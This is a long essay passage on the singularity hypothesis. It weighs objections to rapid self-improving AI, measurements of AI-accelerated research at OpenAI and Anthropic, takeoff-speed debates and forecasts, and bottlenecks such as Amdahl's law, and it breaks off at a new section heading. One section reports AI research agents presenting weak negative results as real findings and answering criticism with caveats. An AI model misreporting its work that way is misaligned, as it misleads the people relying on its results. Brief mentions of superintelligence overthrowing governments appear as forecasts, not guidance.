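In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he challenges the assumption that rapid growth would continue far beyond that level. He considers this assumption extraordinary and wants correspondingly strong evidence for it.

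The philosopher David Chalmers, in a well-known defence of the singularity, proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. These are good objections, and defenders of the singularity need better evidence.

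**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in the people working on them.

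But the model above already includes this effect as β, and the semiconductor figures suggest strong feedback. An 18-fold increase in research is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so λ/β was about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Davidson and colleagues give the same figure for computing power per dollar. They expect a lower number when only cognitive work counts as an input, and a further drop as chips approach physical limits.

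An AI-driven loop can therefore accelerate even while ideas get much harder to find. Thorstad's stronger point is that β may change, so an estimate from one period doesn't show what happens many orders of magnitude later.

If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does its share instantly. If AI does its share ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 5.3 times faster. Mining, factory building or power generation could be the bottleneck.

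Yudkowsky's partial answer is that capable agents, unlike uranium bricks, look for ways around obstacles. Companies would also have a strong incentive to redesign research to rely less on its slow steps. But some slow steps may remain, and even one is enough to limit the overall speed-up. The speed-up can still be large. If it were tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

**Physical limits.** Thorstad notes that packing more transistors into a chip creates more heat, that new plants cost billions of dollars, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. He is right that growth must eventually stop, but the limits could be far away. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone could increase effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude before hitting its limits, and that better chips could add about six more. These estimates are very uncertain,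 and Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop well below any fundamental limit because of its starting design or the available training data.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. He cites chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

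This objection depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord notes that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of the odds of winning. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad can reply that defenders still have to say which measure matters and why growth in it would produce better AI designers. The labour-explosion model uses a clear measure, the number of AI researchers, but does not explain the growth of intelligence.

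### How much of the research AI can do

Since Thorstad wrote, AI companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much of this research AI already does. The results depend heavily on whether a task has a clear test of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as how efficiently a small language model trains.

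OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers everyday work inside the company. It estimates that in October 2026, agents independently completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model produces answers. The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

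The 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers may avoid giving agents tasks that look hopeless, which would raise the figure, or give them harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

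Agents are also much less dependable than these task lengths suggest. Naam compares OpenAI's internal data with an extrapolation from benchmarks for September. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, while OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. A researcher who needs a reliable result must still check much of the work.

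Much AI research has no fixed score for an agent to improve. Researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed. To test agents on such work, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

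They chose this design because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never made a major change of course.

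The agents also had enough feedback and money. Across dozens of revisions, AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They spent less than half of their model budgets. A second test on one of the questions used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Claude Opus 4.8 and had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. But the graders' preferences can't easily explain the agents' failure to follow concrete instructions, including a strict page limit. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found a similar weakness when agents chose their own topics. AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and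 low in novelty.

### Whether research at Anthropic has sped up

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this speedup, and the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

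According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

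METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic sped up when it began training reasoning models at large scale.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, where AI research agents do best.

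The finding matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, and agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

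### Which values of r are still possible

A doubling in the speed of research could come before an explosion or be a one-time gain. The formula r = 1 + λ − β applies only once AI does all of the research. Until then, progress can speed up because AI takes over more kinds of task, whether r is above or below 1.

If λ is 0.8 and the difficulty of finding ideas stays the same for the moment, doubling the pace of progress takes about 2.4 times as much research labour. That is equivalent to Anthropic adding 1.4 equally capable AI researchers for every human one. This would be a remarkable contribution, but it is not evidence about β, which determines whether the gains would continue.

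Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to keep compounding after AI has taken over the research, r must be above 1. Mowshowitz emphasises METR's finding that there are no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. This is some evidence for a high r, but METR looked only about a year ahead and studied a company where people still direct the research.

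An r below 1 also fits the evidence. AI could take over coding and routine experiments, raise the pace two- or threefold, and then add little more as ideas got harder to find. If computing power kept growing, progress could continue exponentially at the new, faster rate.

Full automation could also take much longer than Anthropic's figures suggest. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents struggled to design sound experiments, judge their own results and abandon bad approaches. If people still have to do that work, they will limit the pace, and the value of r for a fully automated loop won't matter yet.

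AI already contributes enough to AI research to show that the loop is real, but the agents' failures show that it does not yet run without people. The 2026 results give little reason to favour values above 1 over values below it within the range from −0.2 to 1.58.

Researchers could get better evidence soon after AI had taken over nearly all the work. In the earlier example with computing power fixed, one doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23% if r is 1.3 and lowers it by 13% if r is 0.8. METR's confidence interval is too wide to show either change. But after four doublings, growth would be 2.3 times as fast as at the start if r is 1.3, and 0.57 times as fast if r is 0.8.

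## Gradual or sudden, and whether anyone can see past the change

Besides the idea that machines will improve themselves, singularitarians often claim that the change will be abrupt and that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. Either claim could be true without the other. An earthquake is abrupt, but engineers can predict fairly well which buildings will fall. English has changed gradually for a thousand years, yet nobody in 1026 could have said what it would sound like now.

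### Soft and hard takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the transition to superhuman AI. Vinge (2005) called it soft if it takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. He called it hard if it happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. He said Kurzweil and Moravec describe a soft takeoff. His example of a hard one was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which engineered cells become intelligent and overrun humanity.

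Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He thought an innocent experiment or the last stage of an arms race could trigger a hard takeoff, which would resemble a natural disaster and might be beyond any rational planning. In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians' email list, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, ahead of no singularity at all.

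His definition of a hard takeoff combines speed with lack of warning, but a fast transition can follow years of warning. AI has already had many visible precursors, so it is now hard to imagine a takeoff that surprises everyone. The final stage could still be fast, but 100 hours is far less than the roughly three months that Davidson and colleagues give for training a leading model. AI systems would have to improve themselves enormously in that time without such a training run, or find a much quicker way to train. A takeoff lasting months would not require either.

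### More's surge

In the same 1998 discussion, Max More argued against a sudden change and expected a surge instead of a singularity. He doubted that human-level AI would lead almost at once to superintelligence, since people already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to raise it. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because however fast it thought, it would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations.

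Four years later he treated the surge as one kind of singularity. In the exchange between More and Kurzweil, he gave the word three meanings:

- A *wall* is a prediction horizon that people cannot usefully see past.
- An *AI-singularity*, which he associated with Moravec, happens when superintelligent AI follows immediately on human-level AI and runs away from humanity, whose place in the world is no longer guaranteed.
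- A *surge* is a very rapid but continuous transformation of the human condition, in which the rate of change need not come anywhere near infinity.

More expected a surge rather than an abrupt change. Different people could be at different stages at the same time, and he thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He still called the surge a singularity because it would be brief by historical standards and because present-day humans would find the result largely incomprehensible. Much of the change would therefore still be unpredictable.

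More and Kurzweil hardly disagreed about dates. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, with a range from 2020 to 2100, and Kurzweil remarked that this might be only five years from his own date of 2045. More mainly objected to treating the outcome as inevitable, because he considered it only very likely.

Max More returned to the subject in 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He still expects economic, organisational and psychological obstacles to turn an explosion into a surge. He also distinguishes accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, and asks whether people could keep the acceleration and avoid the other two.

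### Christiano's doubling test

More never said how fast a surge could be. In 1998 he allowed that large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more precise test in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely.

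To double in n years, output must grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even a slow takeoff therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, a rate few countries have ever sustained for that long.

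Christiano's test doesn't separate people who expect a mathematical singularity from people who don't. Suppose output follows the r = 2 law, so that it is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. Output then doubles between eight and four years before the singularity. The first one-year doubling starts only two years before the singularity, so the takeoff counts as slow. The same is true for any r between 1 and 3, because growth stays moderate long enough for output to complete a four-year doubling before growth becomes extreme.

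Robin Hanson is the best-known critic of the idea that a single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else, but his model, in which the economy jumps between growth rates, could produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Suppose the economy went within a few months from growing 3% a year to doubling every three months, the slower of the rates Hanson has suggested for a new economic era. Output would then double within a year after decades of ordinary growth.

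Output may be a late sign of change, which is a weakness of the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, then an AI forecaster at a research institute, argued in 2020 that, before growth rose much, AI could put people in a position they could not recover from. Christiano's own recent forecast illustrates the problem. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down. If that happened and output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would count as fast, because the four years before the doubling would have been mostly ordinary growth.

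In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes a measure closer to the technology itself. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI very early but a very slow takeoff. They agree with more worried people about when human-level AI will arrive, but expect the physical world to change much later.

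### Whether one project could outrun the world

Growth in world output doesn't show who controls that output. In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project, perhaps a small one, could improve so quickly that it became more powerful than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of its rivals. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small set of changes, yet only humans reached the moon. He concluded that a few insights into how minds work could produce a huge gain in ability. An AI system that could rewrite its own code would then add further gains within weeks or even hours, too fast for its rivals to catch up. They couldn't easily copy parts of it either, because a piece of one mind might be useless in another with a different design.

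Hanson thought that intelligence depends mainly on a stock of useful knowledge and skills too large for a small team to build alone. Competing projects would buy, copy and steal each other's improvements, so they would all advance together. He also cited the first farmers and the first industrial nations, who gained a great deal, but their methods spread, and none of them came to outweigh the rest of the world combined.

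The evidence so far favours Hanson on competition. The scenario *AI 2027* puts China's best models about six months behind the leading American ones in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a review by the same team, says this is about right and cites a measured gap of about four months, but says the true gap is probably larger. Leading models also cost far too much for a small team to train. But they get most of their knowledge from one general training process, which is less like Hanson's picture of many separately built skills.

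The value of a four-month lead depends on the speed of the takeoff, so the gap alone doesn't settle the question. If both projects sped up tenfold and stayed four months apart, the leader's advantage would grow from four months of progress at the ordinary pace to more than three years. In a 100-hour takeoff, a one-week lead would let the leader finish before its rival started. Hanson could therefore be right about how competitive AI development is today but wrong about how it ends.

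People still debate the question publicly. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) includes a notice from the trading firm Jane Street, which hosted a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011 and announced a new panel on the subject for October 2026.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast of a takeoff with specific dates. In its month-by-month scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, then takes over AI research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. The takeoff lasts about nine months, much longer than the 100 hours in one of Vinge's scenarios but much shorter than the years in the other.

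The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every later year less, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably happen later.

They have since revised their dates several times and changed which milestone they forecast. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A harder one is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI.

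| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had pushed back its forecasts and now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the non-profit he and his co-authors run, moved the dates earlier. METR's time horizons were doubling faster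 than the group had assumed, and programming agents had become much more useful.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone would account for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

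They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's very uncertain estimate or on figures from Anthropic.

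Agreement between forecasting methods can inspire too much confidence, as the August update shows. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive had given almost the same answer, and he took this as some reason for confidence, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. By November, the group had moved its dates by more than a year because of one outside report.

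In August the group also lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because it began to count the time needed to retrain models with each new method. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, worried that the model still left out other slow steps. He gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the stretch from automated coder to top-expert AI last at least six months.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that even Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts that people revised after METR's report, and includes many sceptics.

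### How often technologies jump

Some idea of how often technologies jump makes it easier to judge claims that a change will be sudden. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden advances in 37 technological trends and published the results in 2020. It measured each advance by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once.

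The atomic bomb is the most dramatic case. The energy released by a kilogram of explosive had risen slowly for centuries, and the first bombs raised it by as much as the old trend would have in several thousand years. But early bombs were so expensive that explosive energy per dollar did not jump in the same way. Whether there is a break depends partly on the measure, as it does with ordinary growth.

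A random sample of 37 technology trends would probably contain fewer than ten such events, because AI Impacts looked partly at cases that people had suggested because they seemed abrupt. Many of the trends also cover more than a century, so the chance of a large jump in any one trend in any one year is well below 1%.

These figures count against expecting AI to leap a century ahead overnight, but they are weaker evidence about a takeoff that lasts months. None of the 37 technologies could do the research that improved it. A self-improving system could also transform the world through smooth but very fast progress, with no jump. And a jump does not have to matter much. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, made the list because it was so much larger than earlier ships, but it failed as a passenger liner.

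### Predicting a mind greater than one's own

Vinge argues that predicting a smarter mind requires being at least as smart. His argument does not depend on how quickly such a mind arrives. Anyone who could always predict a stronger chess player's moves could play them and be just as strong. By the same reasoning, people cannot predict in detail what a superintelligence will do, even if it takes a century to arrive.

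The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the moves, not the result. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you without knowing how. Yudkowsky made this point himself in 2008. The prediction works because everyone knows that a chess player is trying to win. The result of a superintelligence's actions is therefore hard to predict as much because of uncertainty about its goals as because of its intelligence.

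In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whoever builds a superintelligence can influence what it values, and that its values will largely determine what it does with the world. Someone who knew those values could predict the broad outcome without following its thoughts, provided that the builders made no serious mistake, which is a demanding condition. Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody can anticipate anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has any reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another.

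Hanson's answer requires no knowledge of what any mind values or thinks, because selection and economics still apply if many minds compete. Suppose that software minds can copy themselves cheaply. Those that do so whenever it is profitable will soon be the most numerous, and competition between the copies will push wages down towards the cost of running one more. The argument fails without competition, for example if one system controls everything or the minds agree to limit copying.

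How abrupt the takeoff is therefore affects what people can foresee. Hanson's economics would be the better guide after a gradual takeoff with many competitors, but after a sudden takeoff by one project, a forecaster would need to know the goals of that project's AI.

Hanson also rejected the comparison between humans facing a superintelligence and goldfish facing humans. Goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can, so a superintelligence could explain at least some of its ideas to them, and they could work out others.

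Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, went further and argued that humans might make simple, useful predictions about greater minds without understanding them. He used insects as an example. A butterfly doesn't understand human society, but it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with people.

His examples also show that simple predictions can hold for a long time and then fail when it matters most. A butterfly's rule about large animals, for instance, gives it no warning of insecticide or of a plan to build houses on its meadow.

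The physicist Michael Nielsen thought the word "unpredictable" was too strong. Predicting an election means having good reason to think some results more likely than others, even without being certain who will win. He added that even an AI that dominated the world would face some limits. It could not send signals faster than light, for instance, and some mathematical problems would take it impossibly long to solve.

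In 1998 Vinge weakened his claim, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. In his 2005 talk he described the world beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" rather than unknowable. Hanson complained that this left little more than the claim that superhuman minds will bring big changes. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but an accelerationist could also accept it, since any acceleration makes the future harder to foresee.

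### A horizon that moves

More's prediction horizon need not be a fixed date. In the 2002 exchange, he pointed out that as progress speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon keeps moving into the future.

Suppose, for example, that people can foresee as much change as 20 years would bring at the 2026 pace, and the pace doubles every ten years.

| Year | How far ahead people can see | Where the horizon lies |
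|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12.5 years | 2038 |
| 2036 | 7.6 years | 2043 |
| 2046 | 4.3 years | 2050 |
| 2056 | 2.3 years | 2058 |

Nobody ever reaches the horizon in this example, because the pace grows exponentially. If technology instead followed a law with a finite-time singularity, the horizon would approach the date of the singularity without ever passing it, and so would become a wall. Whether More or Vinge had the better picture thus depends partly on the growth law.

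The ability to see past the change also depends on whether people's foresight improves. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with their technology and so understand change better. He told More that any change would be comprehensible to someone at the time, though that someone might be a superintelligence. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, had listed two routes to this: very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. People who took either route could see further ahead as the change progressed.

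Vinge objected that the word "horizon" suggests the same people are looking out before and after the change. He wrote in 1998 that an embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say the embryo has merely seen further. If minds could merge, divide and copy parts of themselves, it might not be clear who had kept up with the change. This is a good objection to saying that "we" will understand the future, but it does not show that the future is unknowable.

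### Forecasts for 2099

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has a chapter on the year 2099, in which humans who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with biological neurons. In his exchange with More, he forecasts more exactly that one cent will buy computing power equal to that of the whole human race in around 2059. Both dates fall after 2045, when he expects the singularity.

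Anyone who thinks that nothing beyond the singularity can be foreseen has to give up both forecasts. Kurzweil avoids the contradiction by treating the singularity as a surge rather than a wall, with somebody able to understand each stage of it. But a superintelligence that understands the events of 2099 as they happen does not help a human predict them a century earlier. A moving horizon does not justify the forecasts either. In the example above, people in 2026 can see only to 2038, and people thirty years later can see only to 2058.

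The forecast about computing power also faces Yudkowsky's objection that smarter designers would no longer follow a trend set by human engineers. Such designers might beat the trend by decades, or run into a physical limit and fall behind it.

Some statements about 2099 can still be made even if detailed forecasts cannot. Physical limits will still hold, and a forecaster can say what should follow if many minds are competing, or if one system with known goals is in control. *AI 2027* takes this conditional approach, describing in detail one ending in which the race to build AI continues and another in which it slows down.

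Transpolitica connects the word "singularity" with this kind of branching future through the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell used "singular points" for situations where a tiny cause decides a large outcome, such as a rock loosened by frost on a mountaintop. A push too small to notice determines which of two valleys it falls into. Prediction is impossible here for a different reason from Vinge's. An observer may know both valleys well and still not know where the rock will land, and a greater intelligence might do little better without measuring the push. But someone standing next to the rock while it is still balanced can choose which valley it falls into.

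## What slows acceleration down

A person can accept that AI is improving very fast and still expect decades of gradual change. New technology reaches people through many steps, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others. Max More expected a surge instead of a singularity largely for this reason. People still have to do whatever AI can't, experiments and construction take physical time, companies are slow to adopt what researchers invent, and laws and organisations change more slowly still.

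### The slowest necessary step

Even if AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly, the remaining tenth keeps the whole from becoming more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

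| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster, further speed adds little to the overall speed-up. Increasing that share from 90% to 99% helps a great deal, because it raises the limit on the overall speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Two people who expect a tenfold and a hundredfold speed-up may therefore disagree about only 9% of the work.

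The formula covers a single project, and some slow steps matter less when a company runs many projects at once. If the slow step is a ten-day wait for a chemical test, the company can run a hundred projects in parallel. Each test still takes ten days, but total output rises a hundredfold. If the step instead takes ten days of an expert's work, the number of available experts limits total output.

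Something similar happens across an economy. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend mostly on the necessary tasks that are hardest to improve. As computing gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things such as care and housing, so each further improvement in computing adds less to growth. In their model, growth can stay steady even if automation continues forever, as long as some necessary tasks always remain for people. This helps explain why productivity growth slowed during decades when computers became millions of times cheaper.

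### Experiments and factories

A medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however intelligent its designers are. But better judgement could produce more new drugs without making any trial shorter. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, so a system that could identify the successful ones in advance would produce about ten times as many new drugs from the same number of trials.

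AI itself depends on construction. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power systems and chips between 2025 and 2032. That is an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. Davidson and colleagues expect the feedback loops in chips to be much slower than the one in software because they require this kind of physical work.

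### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They offer this view of AI as a description of the present, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat the technology.

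They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. The table combines the summary in *Lab vs. Life* with examples from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
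| Innovation | Companies turn those methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between a capable model and a useful product |
| Adoption | People and firms choose to use the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn new ways of working |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Software tailored to each user | The need for many people to agree |

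Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

Many people can also use AI for only a small part of their work. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but adults as a whole used it in between 0.5% and 3.5% of their work hours. If AI doubled what people produced in those hours and changed nothing else, total output would rise by 3.5% at most.

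Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after these stages are complete. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. This limit on prediction resembles More's prediction horizon, except that they place it after decades of gradual change. They also consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, incoherent.

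### What the authors have said since

Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor call this strange because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough therefore tests their view.

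Deployment, or making a technology available, can happen faster than diffusion, or its adoption by users. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. Liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all encourage doctors to be cautious.

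They also changed their minds about the feeling that AI is arriving faster than the internet did. They had dismissed it as a cognitive bias but now think it has a real cause. Early internet users had years to get used to the idea while computers were still expensive, whereas AI users have to decide about each new capability as soon as it appears.

They argue that an AI system can't remove obstacles outside itself through recursive self-improvement. They thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if self-improvement succeeded. METR's tentative estimate that AI causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration makes that concession more important than it was in 2025.

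By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were stressing in their newsletter that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Slow adoption therefore delays the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. Their case for safety depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on how well society prepares. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) agreed with them about the economy, where growth was ordinary and unemployment was below 5%, but not about the risks.

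### More code, slightly more software

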